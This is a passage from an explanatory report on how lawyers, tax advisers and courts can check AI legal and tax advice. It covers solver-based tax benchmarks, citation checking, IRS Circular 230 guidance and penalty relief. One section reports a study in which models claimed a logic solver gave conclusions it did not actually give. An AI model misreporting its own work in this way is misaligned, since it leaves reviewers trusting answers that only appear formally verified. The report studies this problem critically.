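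A made-up case is among the easiest errors to catch, since a search of a legal database will show that it doesn't exist. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports what 17 people who work in public defence in the United States said about their experience with AI. Some found misleading summaries and misread cases harder to detect than invented cases. One described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case, but wrongly describe it as accepting the defence under certain conditions.

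Another participant asked about the standard for declaring a mistrial and got a decision about the later trial of a defendant whose first trial had ended in a mistrial. These errors resemble the near misses that did the most damage in the German experiment. The defenders caught them by reading the cases, but an interview can't show how many others they missed.

They also described quick checks. When they used AI to transcribe recordings, they would search the transcript for a keyword and then play the original at that timestamp. All of them thought a person must verify AI output, although one worried that colleagues under time pressure would be tempted to accept it without checking.

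People without a lawyer may check even less. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. Most posts mentioned no verification. A minority of users compared the answers of several models, and some asked other Reddit users to review the advice before acting on it.

Owens and colleagues conclude that people often acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them. This is plausible, but the researchers had to infer these motives from people's posts, and some people may have checked the advice without mentioning it. Comparing several models is also a weak check if they share the same mistake, as most of them did on Vals AI's question about New York.

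### Judges, lawyers and tax reviewers

Judges seem to have a different problem with risk scores, which they often override. Some US courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found that these scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

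Judges who override risk scores aren't necessarily good at catching wrong ones. A judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that is missing from the software's data, but fatigue or the defendant's manner may also influence her. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse. Such evidence is hard to collect because if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released. Tax authorities have a similar difficulty when an officer dismisses a flagged return without an audit.

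Experiments with practising lawyers are scarce. Worledge and colleagues describe three earlier studies of people using AI for legal work. Two tested students. The third tested four software lawyers and found that they saved a lot of time, but didn't measure any change in their accuracy.

None of the experiments described here tested tax advisers or tax officers. The lawyers on the Buenos Aires project graded explanations but didn't use them to find wrong predictions. Estimates of how often tax professionals would catch bad machine advice therefore rest on studies of students, lay people and tutors.

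Tax professionals know more than most of these participants and may catch more errors, but they work under deadlines and their clients often want a yes. To test them directly, researchers could give tax advisers a mix of the original and broken versions of the 36 tax strategies from the experiments on language models. One group could get a written rationale with each plan and another could get arguments for and against it. The researchers could then count how many broken plans each group approves.

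## Can advice be made checkable without explaining the model?

A reviewer can check some machine advice without any explanation of the model, provided the system gives its answer in a form she can test. For example, she can rerun a tax calculation or look up a quotation. This works well for arithmetic and rules with exact thresholds, but much less well for disputed facts and vague legal terms. A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem is correct even if nobody understands the proof, whereas a tax program can run without error and still give the wrong answer because a fact was misread.

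### A model that writes code and a solver that runs it

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates the case into Prolog, the logic language that the loophole prototype also used. A solver then derives the tax from the coded rules and facts by fixed steps. The model remains opaque, but the code contains every rule and fact behind the result, and anyone can rerun it.

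The test cases came from a dataset called SARA. Its creators took nine sections of the US tax code, edited them to remove ambiguity, and wrote 376 short cases about invented taxpayers. They also translated every section and case into Prolog by hand. Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 cases that ask how much tax someone owes, and they counted an answer as right only if it matched to the dollar. They compared three methods:

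- The model reads the statute and the facts and works out the tax itself.
- The model codes both the statute and the facts, and the solver computes the tax.
- The model codes only the facts, with five similar translated cases as examples, and the solver applies the hand-coded statute.

The system declines to answer if the code fails to run or takes longer than ten seconds. In a stricter version, the model answers twice and the system declines unless the answers agree. The study covered nine models, and these are some of the results for OpenAI's:

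| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Cost per taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, codes statute and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, codes statute and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, codes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5, codes facts only, two runs agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |
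| GPT-4.1, direct answer agrees with coded facts | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143 |

Adding a solver can reduce the number of right answers. GPT-5 got 23 fewer of the 100 cases right when it also had to code the statute, because the system declined to answer 34 of them. The number of wrong answers also fell. Two smaller reasoning models produced no usable program for 97 of the cases. Results were much better when people had already coded the statute.

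### One taxpayer, two filing statuses

The code that Han and colleagues generated from US tax forms includes the 2025 limit on deducting state and local taxes. The limit starts at $40,000 and falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. For a married person who files separately, all three dollar amounts are halved.

Take a single woman with an income of $560,000 who paid $45,000 in state and local taxes. A model reads her file and writes three facts into the code: her filing status, her income and the tax she paid. The solver then computes

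40,000 − 0.30 × (560,000 − 500,000) = 22,000

She paid more than that, so she can deduct $22,000. If her top tax rate is 35%, the deduction saves her $7,700.

Suppose the file still contains letters about a husband she has divorced, and the model records her as married and filing separately. The formula gives 20,000 − 0.30 × 310,000, which is negative, so the minimum of $5,000 applies. The smaller deduction alone costs her $5,950. The code still runs and the arithmetic is right. A second run could easily repeat the misreading.

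But the mistake is in a single line that gives the client's filing status, and an adviser who knows her would spot it at once. The adviser wouldn't need to know why the model wrote that line. A prose answer might never have mentioned the filing status it was based on.

### What an error costs

Jurayj and colleagues used US tax penalties to put a price on each error:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tax figure too high | The full overpayment |
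| Too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax | 20% of the shortfall |
| Too low by a smaller amount | Nothing |
| System declines to answer | $270, the average American's cost of filing |

The average over all 100 cases is the price at which a company could offer the service, pay for its mistakes and break even. The lowest was $15.78, for GPT-5 with hand-coded rules and a single run. (The text of the paper credits this price to the version with two runs, but the results table puts that version at $29.28.)

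Requiring two runs to agree removed three wrong answers but nearly doubled the total cost of the 100 cases, from $1,578 to $2,928. The increase came entirely from refusals, which rose from five, costing $1,350, to ten, costing $2,700. Errors cost $228 either way, so the three that disappeared had apparently cost nothing, presumably because they were small underpayments. A client who later got a bill for the missing tax, with interest, might put the cost of those errors higher.

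The formula favours systems that underestimate tax. If the woman in the example overpays by $5,950, the whole amount counts as a cost. If she owes $150,000 and underpays by the same amount, the cost is zero, because the shortfall is less than 10% of her tax.

SARA's taxpayers are also unusually rich. A system that told all of them they owed nothing would cost $16,227 per case. The penalty is 20% of the shortfall, so they must owe more than $81,000 on average. The prices are useful for comparing methods on the same cases, but they don't predict what mistakes would cost on ordinary returns.

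### Declining to answer

A firm with human experts may prefer a system that often declines to answer. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to agree with the answer from its coded facts, the system answered 47 of 100 cases, all correctly, and an expert would have to handle the other 53. With only 47 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

This safeguard responds to broken code and disagreement between runs, but not to missing facts. If a file doesn't give the taxpayer's filing status, a model may fill in "single" on both runs, and the answers will agree. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who represent themselves in court, warns that models are likely to invent things when facts are sparse. It says the most likely bad outcome is that a model accepts the user's mistaken legal premise and builds on it. A safer design would stop the program whenever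 a required fact has no source in the file.

Declining also reduces coverage. In *DeonticBench* (2026), by Dou, Brena and colleagues, models that wrote Prolog declined more often than models that answered directly, but gave fewer wrong answers. On the benchmark's 35 hard SARA cases, where the model has to code the statute itself, the best result was 44%, from o3. Many of the failures were programs that ran normally but computed the wrong tax.

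### Errors in translation

Newer models have narrowed the gap between direct answers and the solver, at least on familiar questions. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, repeated the SARA test with hand-coded rules and then changed the numbers in both the statute and the cases. The table gives the percentage of tax amounts that each model got exactly right:

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, changed | Solver, original | Solver, changed |
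|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 66 | 83 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 62 | 88 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 73 | 88 | 81 |

Part of the success on the original cases may come from memory. In a quiz where models had to pick out SARA's exact wording from close paraphrases, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90% even after a correction for guessing. When the numbers changed, results were usually more stable with the solver, although Gemini's performance dropped almost as much with it as without it.

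The contrast was sharper on yes-or-no questions that involve arithmetic, where Gemini's accuracy fell from 99% to 75% without the solver and stayed at 98% with it. However, the false statements in the changed questions were off by only 1% to 5%, so those questions may also have been harder. On yes-or-no questions without arithmetic, such as who counts as a dependant, direct answers were more accurate than the solver's (92% against 80% for Gemini).

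People had coded the rules correctly, so the errors that remained when the models used the solver came from their translation of the case descriptions. Those descriptions were shorter and tidier than a real client's file would be.

The strongest recent result is on tax forms. Han and colleagues found that GPT-6 got 38% of the 2025 test returns right without code or web search, and 95% with code it wrote in one pass. Correcting the code against sample returns raised this to 100%. But the test returns ran only about 73% of the code's branches, the alternative paths that depend on a taxpayer's circumstances.

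Han and colleagues also tried a stricter check. They compared 50 boxes from code that Claude Opus 5.5 had written with reference versions. An AI coding tool proved that 43 pairs always give the same result, and for the other seven it found inputs on which they differ. Six of the differences came from mistakes in Opus's code, and the seventh came from a mistake in the reference code, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. This check doesn't depend on which returns the testers choose, but it requires two versions of the code and would miss a mistake that both share.

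It also matters whether the model runs the solver itself. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked five models to translate questions about confidentiality agreements into logic, run a solver and report the result. When the researchers ran the code themselves, the solver often did not give the conclusion the model had reported. The rate ranged from 15% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for Qwen2.5-72B (29% if unusable code doesn't count). In these cases, a reviewer would have seen an answer that seemed to come from formal logic but didn't. Jurayj and colleagues avoided this problem by running the solver outside the model, and any system advertised as giving checkable answers should do the same.

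### Tax law as code

The best results on SARA depended on people who had already translated the statute. Governments could do this themselves. France has used a program to compute income tax since 1990, but it is written in a language that the tax authority invented, and few people can still maintain it. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes how researchers worked out the rules of that language and built a tool, Mlang, to translate the program into modern code. They checked the results against the authority's private test cases, and the authority began moving to Mlang. The tests show that Mlang gives the results the authority expects, but they can't show that those results follow the law.

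*Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language designed to stay closer to the statute. Laws often state a general rule and put the exceptions somewhere else, and Catala lets a programmer do the same. The code sits beside the legal text it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two provision by provision. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, lawyers and programmers are meant to write the code together.

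Turning law into code takes a lot of expert time. Communications of the ACM reports that the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky and the computer scientist Jonathan Protzenko coded the US rule that exempts the first $250,000 of profit on the sale of a home. Protzenko counted "like nine layers of exceptions". The two spent hours on one fine point, although Lawsky teaches the provision every year.

*Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) estimates that each section of tax law takes hours to code. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and lawmakers keep amending it. Han and colleagues estimate that Direct File, the IRS's own filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years of work.

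Lorenzo and colleagues tested whether language models could write the Catala code instead. In one example about housing benefits, the human version applied a rule from January to the end of September 2023, while the model's version extended it to the end of December. Anyone who claimed in November would get the wrong calculation. The researchers mostly scored the model's code by how closely it resembled human code, and a wrong date barely changes that score. Tests on actual claims would catch such errors more reliably, but few exist for Catala.

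Programmers also make legal choices without noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how researchers who could not get the source code for French housing benefits rebuilt the calculation and met with the officials who write the rules. They found three types of small choices that had gone unnoticed. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, explains that the machine can't do any legal reasoning, so the programmer has to make sure the code captures both the letter and the intent of the law. Published code at least lets outsiders look for these choices.

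### What a citation check catches

Most legal questions can't be answered by a calculation, so legal research tools offer another kind of check by linking their answers to sources. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested how well software can do this checking by planting errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and giving language models access to legal databases. GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misdescribed sources and 53% of the wrong page references.

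The differences make sense because a program can compare a quotation with the original word for word, but it has to understand a ruling to tell whether a brief misdescribes the case. At the detection rate for misdescribed cases, it would miss one in six on average. Some page references were hard to check only because the public has no easy access to page numbers, a problem courts or publishers could fix. These rates also leave out false alarms, which take up a reviewer's time.

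Answers based on retrieved documents still contain unsupported statements. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested eight systems that search a collection of legal texts and answer from what they find. The most reliable used GPT-5. The weakest, built on a small Llama model, made unsupported claims in nearly half of answers. Most of the errors were single claims in otherwise sound answers, so a reviewer who finds the first two citations accurate cannot assume the third is too.

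AI models seem to make more errors when they cite case law than when they cite statutes. Lawyers who reviewed AI answers to Japanese bar exam questions found errors in 66.9% of the references to precedents but only 14.8% of the references to statutes, according to *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). Error rates were lower when the prompt included the relevant law. The models tested include o3, from 2025, and today's best models probably do better. But *Who Checks the Citations?* compared eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and found no consistent fall in the rate of faulty legal citations.

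A model can also have access to the right source and still misapply it. GPT-6, for example, made mistakes on tax returns even though it could search the web. A reviewer who confirms only that the source exists hasn't checked whether the model applied it correctly.

### Reasonable salaries and business purposes

Some questions have no answer that a solver could compute. Suppose a company pays the owner's daughter $120,000 for part-time bookkeeping, and the law allows a deduction only for a "reasonable" salary. A programmer could set a limit of $60,000, but that would invent a rule. The program could instead ask the user whether the salary is reasonable, which would leave the user to answer the legal question. As Lorenzo and colleagues point out, logic can represent legal reasoning as long as people supply the values for vague terms, and Catala code encodes only one interpretation.

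Having to choose one reading is somewhat useful because it exposes gaps and contradictions in the text. A tool could also compute the tax under both readings, which would at least show the adviser how much money depends on the word. SARA can't be used to test any of this because its statutes were edited to remove the ambiguity.

Purposes raise a similar difficulty. A plan like o1-preview's common trust fund scheme could satisfy every coded provision and still fail in court because it offers no real prospect of profit. If a rule requires a business purpose, someone has to enter "yes" or "no", and the solver accepts either. The evidence may be in emails, or it may be that the deal made no sense without the tax saving.

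Even ordinary legal conclusions often rest on unstated assumptions. Wang and colleagues reviewed conclusions that earlier annotators had drawn from confidentiality agreements and found that 71 they had accepted did not strictly follow from the text. One agreement, for instance, limited the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". The conclusion that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer might assume that it does without noticing, but a solver can't derive the conclusion unless that assumption is stated.

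Wang and colleagues propose using this strictness to direct the reviewer's attention. A solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make a conclusion follow, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. In the salary example, the solver would find that the deduction holds if $120,000 is reasonable pay for the work, and the adviser could look up what other companies pay part-time bookkeepers. Wang and colleagues have not tested the idea with lawyers.

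## What must lawyers and tax advisers understand before they pass machine advice on?

Under US professional rules, an adviser should understand an AI tool in general terms and check its output in detail, but she doesn't have to explain how the model reached a particular answer. She is responsible for wrong advice whichever tool she used. These rules work well for mistakes she can find by looking something up, but much less well for mistakes she could find only by redoing the research.

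### Circular 230

Circular 230 is the set of Treasury regulations for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. The agency's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) enforces it. A practitioner who breaks the rules can face public censure, suspension or disbarment from tax practice, and a fine of up to the gross income from the misconduct. In the IRS's published text, the sections on competence, firm procedures and written advice took effect in June 2014, long before advisers had language models.

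Competence means the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter needs. An adviser who lacks it can study the law or consult an expert. Diligence applies to the returns and other papers she prepares, and to the correctness of what she tells the IRS or her client.

An adviser who gives written advice must also base it on reasonable factual and legal assumptions, make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, and apply the law to them. She may not rely on anyone's statement or forecast if doing so would be unreasonable. The test is what a reasonable practitioner would have done in the circumstances.

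How much a tax adviser may rely on information depends on its source. She can generally accept a client's facts in good faith without verifying them, but she must ask questions if they look wrong or incomplete. She can also rely on a colleague's work. If an associate calculates the depreciation for a return, the IRS presumes that the partner was diligent, provided she took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating the associate.

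That presumption covers the work of "another person". A program is not a person in the ordinary sense, so a partner who gets the same figures from a language model probably has to show that she checked them.

### What the IRS asked for in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the OPR issued Alert 2026-19, which applies Circular 230 to generative AI. The OPR says the duties of competence, diligence and confidentiality "remain unchanged". *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints the alert in full.

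According to the OPR, competence requires advisers to understand the "operational mechanics, limitations, and risks" of AI systems, including how a system develops content and where bias or errors may arise. Diligence requires them to verify the facts, citations and calculations in the output, and to review every AI-generated document thoroughly before it goes to a client or the IRS. For written advice, they must also read the cases that the AI cites.

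A sensible reading of "operational mechanics" is that an adviser should know, for example, that a language model can invent a source, and whether her tool searches current law. If the tool's database stops in March, she has to look for later amendments herself. The phrase can't mean the reasons for an individual answer, because nobody can supply those. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that even the makers of these products lack clarity about how they work.

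The OPR's account of the technology is unreliable. It describes generative AI as continually evolving and learning from itself, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. They change when the developer trains or replaces the model.

According to the alert, "If the system's logic is opaque, reliance may be unreasonable under section 10.37." This probably means that an adviser can't rely on an opaque system's output alone. Every large language model is opaque in this sense, but the sentence probably doesn't ban their use, because the OPR also tells practitioners to treat AI text as a starting point and review it.

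The sentence comes straight after a requirement to confirm financial forecasts, inputs and formulas. Opacity does more harm there than in legal arguments, which an adviser can at least test against the statute. Suppose a system values a family company at $4 million for a gift tax return without giving a formula or comparable sales. The adviser can check that figure only by doing a separate valuation.

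Whoever runs a firm's tax practice is responsible for supervision. They need procedures for training staff, handling data, monitoring accuracy and vetting outside tools, and records showing that the firm follows them. Under Circular 230, they face discipline if, through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence, they fail to take reasonable steps and someone at the firm then shows a pattern of violations, so a single bad memo would not normally be enough.

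The alert formally creates no new duties, but the OPR reads the existing ones broadly. In late 2024 the IRS proposed amending Circular 230 to require technological competence, and the OPR now derives much the same requirement from the existing rule. The IRS could reply that the amendment would only spell out what competence already meant. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Professionals Subject to New Requirements Proposed By the IRS*, the proposal described familiarity with technology as increasingly part of competence.

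### Client data and fees

An adviser who pastes a client's return into a public chatbot may be breaking the law, even if the answer is correct. The tax code imposes civil and criminal penalties on preparers who disclose or use return information without authorisation, and Circular 230 adds professional discipline if they do so wilfully. The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility tells practitioners to use only secure AI systems that their firm has approved. It also warns that a tool may use one client's data to answer a question about another client.

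This can happen if a vendor trains its model on what users type, or if a firm's assistant searches every client's files at once. Under the California guidance, lawyers should therefore find out how a product stores and uses information rather than rely on the vendor's marketing. An assistant with ongoing access to a firm's email needs tighter limits than a chatbot that receives only one prompt.

Circular 230 bars contingent fees, with some exceptions, but its only limit on the amount of a fee is that it may not be "unconscionable". The OPR goes further in the alert and says that practitioners should pass on the savings from AI. It warns that billing for time nobody spent may break the rule, depending on facts such as whether there is a pattern across clients.

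Under the California guidance, a lawyer may bill for the time she spends writing prompts and reviewing output. A general subscription counts as overhead, but she may charge for a tool used on one client's matter if the fee agreement discloses it. She can't add a markup without the client's informed written consent.

These rules affect how much checking an adviser can afford. Suppose a memo that used to take ten hours at $400 an hour now takes four, nearly all spent checking a machine draft. Under hourly billing, the client pays $1,600 instead of $4,000, and the adviser is paid for the time she spends checking. Under a flat fee, each extra hour of checking reduces her profit.

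### What the bar asks

The American Bar Association (ABA) addressed many of the same points earlier, in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It advises lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", which they may get by drawing on other people's expertise. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. Williams explains that a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results, an allowance the OPR does not make.

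Since then, state bars have mostly applied existing rules to newer tools. The Alabama State Bar's *artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules* likewise holds that AI creates no new ethical duties. Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) reports that the ABA's AI task force has finished its work and passed it to another part of the organisation.

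New York's court system adopted a model rule, effective in June 2026, that individual judges can choose to apply. It also binds people who represent themselves. The four approaches compare as follows:

| Guidance | Understanding the tool | Checking the output |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Capabilities and limitations | In proportion to tool and task |
| New York model rule (2026) | Capabilities and limitations | Careful review of filings; no fabricated material |
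| California guidance (2026) | Capabilities, data sources, limitations, risks and benefits; reassess periodically | Review, verify and correct whatever the lawyer uses |
| OPR alert (2026) | Operational mechanics, limitations and risks | Verify all facts, citations and calculations |

California's committee adds that competence requires lawyers to keep control of strategy as well as remove invented citations. If a model drafts an audit response that concedes one issue to concentrate on another, the lawyer must still decide whether to concede, even if every citation is correct.

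This is harder with AI agents, which carry out several steps without waiting for instructions. The California guidance forbids lawyers from letting an agent file documents or give legal advice without meaningful review. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon's bar allows agents to interview prospective clients if lawyers meet certain conditions, including understanding how the tools work.

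Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and accountants, to use AI only for supporting tasks, and human intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use, whereas the Californian guidance requires lawyers only to consider telling clients. Disclosure is easy to verify, but it is less clear how to measure whether human work predominates in a memo that a model drafted and a lawyer spent four hours correcting.

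### Invented citations are the easy case

Most public sanctions are for citing cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT. A public database that Williams cites has since logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination. According to the OPR, typical penalties include fines of several thousand dollars, compulsory ethics courses, removal from the case and referral to the state bar.

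Tax and accounting firms have had similar trouble. In July 2025, the Australian government published a report that Deloitte Australia had prepared for it. The report contained invented quotes from a judge and cited reports that don't exist. Deloitte reportedly agreed to refund part of its fee.

A court can find out with one search whether a case exists, and a lawyer who cites a fake one has almost no defence. But lawyers make losing arguments in good faith every day, and a judge who rejects one has no reason to punish the lawyer. The sanctions therefore show which errors courts can easily prove, but they are weak evidence of which errors are most common or cost clients the most.

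An employee might ask a model whether she can deduct the cost of her home office. The model might accurately quote a real case from the 1990s in which an employee won that deduction. An answer based on that case would still be wrong for most employees, because Congress removed the federal deduction for unreimbursed employee expenses starting in 2018. Checking that the citation is genuine would not reveal the error, so an adviser who didn't already know about the change would have to research the question to find it.

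The OPR's list of things to verify covers facts, citations and calculations, which an adviser can check one at a time. Larry's Tax Law's *The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Weighs In* adds conclusions in its summary of the list. That is a fair reading, since diligence covers the correctness of whatever an adviser tells her client, but conclusions are the hardest item to check.

Even a specific warning may not lead lawyers to check their work properly. Ehrlich (2025) quotes a ruling by a special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case. He had told the lawyers that he was concerned about a portion of their research. They cut the invented material and sent a revised brief without telling him that they had used AI. The revised brief still had about half a dozen AI errors.

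In court, the other side also has a reason to look for mistakes. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) addresses whether a lawyer's duties of competence and diligence require her to find an opponent's misstatements and alert the court. No opposing party checks a tax opinion when the adviser writes it, and unless the IRS audits the return, perhaps years later, the opinion may never reach anyone with a reason to look for mistakes.

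### Responsibility without the means to check

The OPR, the ABA and the state bars agree, with good reason, that the human professional remains responsible. The adviser chose to use the tool and chose the task. She has a licence to lose and often has insurance, so her client has someone to complain to and a realistic chance of compensation. If she could blame the software, the client might have to pursue a vendor whose contract disclaims liability. The rule also doesn't need rewriting for every new model.

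Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, analysed all the AI rules and guidelines for New York's courts. He argues that they make the people least able to evaluate AI responsible for doing so, and he found that they repeatedly call for evidence that doesn't exist, such as error rates for particular legal tasks. New York's state bar concedes that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available. Its AI committee questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability.

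Williams finds procedures in place of evidence. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi from June 2026, shows how little these procedures can achieve. The law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with hallucinations, and the court ordered the lawyer to take training courses. Williams objects that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and task required. That criticism is weak in this case, since any lawyer knows that a citation has to exist, but it applies to less obvious errors.

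His objection is strongest against the ABA's idea of proportionate checking. A lawyer who has tested a tool on short documents and found it accurate cannot know whether it will be accurate on a 500-page scanned record, or after the vendor changes the model. Her signature on a filing then shows that she accepts responsibility, not that relying on the tool was reasonable. The problem is worse because, as the experiments on reviewers showed, people often accept a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible reason.

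The objection is weaker against full checking, because an adviser who doesn't know how reliable her tool is can still research the question herself, although this uses up most of the time the tool saved. The OPR expects practitioners to review everything thoroughly and also to pass on savings, but on a difficult question a thorough review may leave little to pass on.

The evidence is also better for some tax work than for law in general. Williams notes that tax filings are uniform enough for a public benchmark to resemble real work, and the tests of AI-written code on sample returns are benchmarks of this kind. There is no comparable test for an opinion on an unusual transaction.

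Lawyers already have the evidence Williams wants for one task, finding relevant documents in large collections. Courts have accepted software for this for more than a decade because lawyers can measure its accuracy on a sample. Suppose a tool sorts 40,000 invoices by whether they qualify for a research credit, and an adviser checks 300 at random and finds no mistakes. If the tool had sorted 1% of the invoices wrongly, or 400, she would have had only about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). She can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 400 are wrong, and can weigh that against the tax at stake.

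A sample policy for law firms from the Illinois attorney regulator, ARDC, requires meticulous review of all AI output, but the managing partner may grant exceptions for mass data processing, where full review would reduce the tool's value. Such an exception makes sense if someone checks a sample of the output. Sampling doesn't help with a single tax opinion, because the client needs that particular answer to be right.

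A regulator can also restrict what the tool does. New York's courts tell their judges and staff that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal writing and research. In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. Named solicitors are accountable for the work, and the client has to approve each step. The system does not propose case law, an area where the regulator saw a high risk of hallucination. That restriction has little effect on the firm's work, since claims for unpaid invoices seldom depend on precedent. A tax adviser could accept the same restriction for routine returns, but not for an opinion that depends on how courts have read the statute.

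## Is a taxpayer who relied on machine advice protected from penalties?

A taxpayer who can show only a machine's answer is probably not protected. US law waives the main penalty for taxpayers who made a reasonable effort to get their tax right, and a competent professional's advice is the classic evidence of that effort. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's advice counts. A separate penalty applies to transactions that have no real purpose or effect apart from saving tax, and good faith is no defence to it.

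### The accuracy penalty

A taxpayer who loses a dispute with the IRS owes the missing tax plus interest. She may also owe an accuracy penalty of 20% of any underpayment that results from negligence or a substantial understatement of tax. An individual's understatement is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax (*Olsen v. Comm'r*, U.S. Tax Court, 2011). A position with substantial authority normally doesn't count towards the understatement, whether a person or a machine suggested it, but this relief doesn't cover tax shelters.

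The taxpayer also escapes the penalty if she proves she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Courts decide this case by case, and the most important factor is generally how hard she tried to work out the correct tax. Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, distinguishes reasonable cause, which depends on what the taxpayer did, from the reasonable basis standard, which depends on legal authority.

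How the taxpayer arrived at a position therefore affects the penalty, but not whether the position is correct. Suppose she claims a deduction on a guess, and her lawyer finds a good argument for it during the audit. The argument may save the deduction, but it isn't evidence that she was careful when she filed.

### Three conditions written for human advisers

The usual test for relying on an adviser comes from *Neonatology Associates* (2000), a Tax Court case that Tax Notes reproduces. Several doctors' businesses had paid inflated premiums for what they called term life insurance. In one year, a medical corporation paid $9,906 to insure its owner, although the insurance itself cost only $1,689.85. She expected to get the remaining $8,200 or so back later, with interest, through a linked policy. The court refused the deduction for the excess, taxed the excess to her as a dividend, and upheld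 penalties against all the taxpayers in the case. A federal appeals court affirmed.

To avoid the penalty by relying on an adviser, a taxpayer must prove all of the following:

1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

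The doctors did not meet the first condition because they had relied on an insurance agent who was not a tax expert and who stood to gain from the sales. The court found the promised tax benefits "simply too good to be true".

It is hard to call a language model a professional, even though it may draw on more tax law than that agent knew, because it has no licence and no duties under Circular 230. The Treasury's regulations on the penalty also describe advice as the analysis or conclusion of a "person" other than the taxpayer. A court that read the condition literally would reject the taxpayer's defence on this ground alone.

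A court could instead focus on the adviser's competence. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which the Tax Court found that a couple had reasonably relied on alliantgroup, a major provider of advice on research credits. A taxpayer who relied on a model would need comparable evidence that it was good at her kind of question, and there is very little such evidence for unusual transactions. She would also have to address any conflict of interest. Reliance on a promoter may be unreasonable, and a company that sells strategies found by a model for a share of the tax saved looks very much like a promoter.

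On the second condition, a chatbot has an advantage over a conversation in an accountant's office, because the saved exchange records exactly what the taxpayer typed. But she may not know which facts are necessary. If she asks whether she can deduct a work trip to Lisbon and doesn't mention that five of the seven days were a holiday, a good accountant would probably ask about this, while a model may answer as if the whole trip was for work.

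The saved exchange also helps with the third condition. The doctors claimed to have relied on lawyers' opinion letters, but no credible evidence showed that any of them had read one. A dated chat from before the filing would at least prove that the taxpayer saw the advice. It would not prove good faith if it showed that she asked the same question five times and kept the only "yes", which agreement bias makes easier to get.

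The doctors also argued that no court had ruled on their product before. The judge replied that the principles were well settled. A court might well give the same answer to a taxpayer who used a novel strategy from a search program.

A taxpayer can sometimes show reasonable cause without meeting this test or hiring her own adviser. In *Janangelo* (2026), which Freeman Law summarises, a wife escaped the accuracy penalty because she had relied on her husband to prepare their joint returns, although he was liable for fraud penalties. Someone who used a chatbot could make a similar argument, citing her inexperience, the difficulty of the question and the checks she made.

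### When taxpayers blame the software

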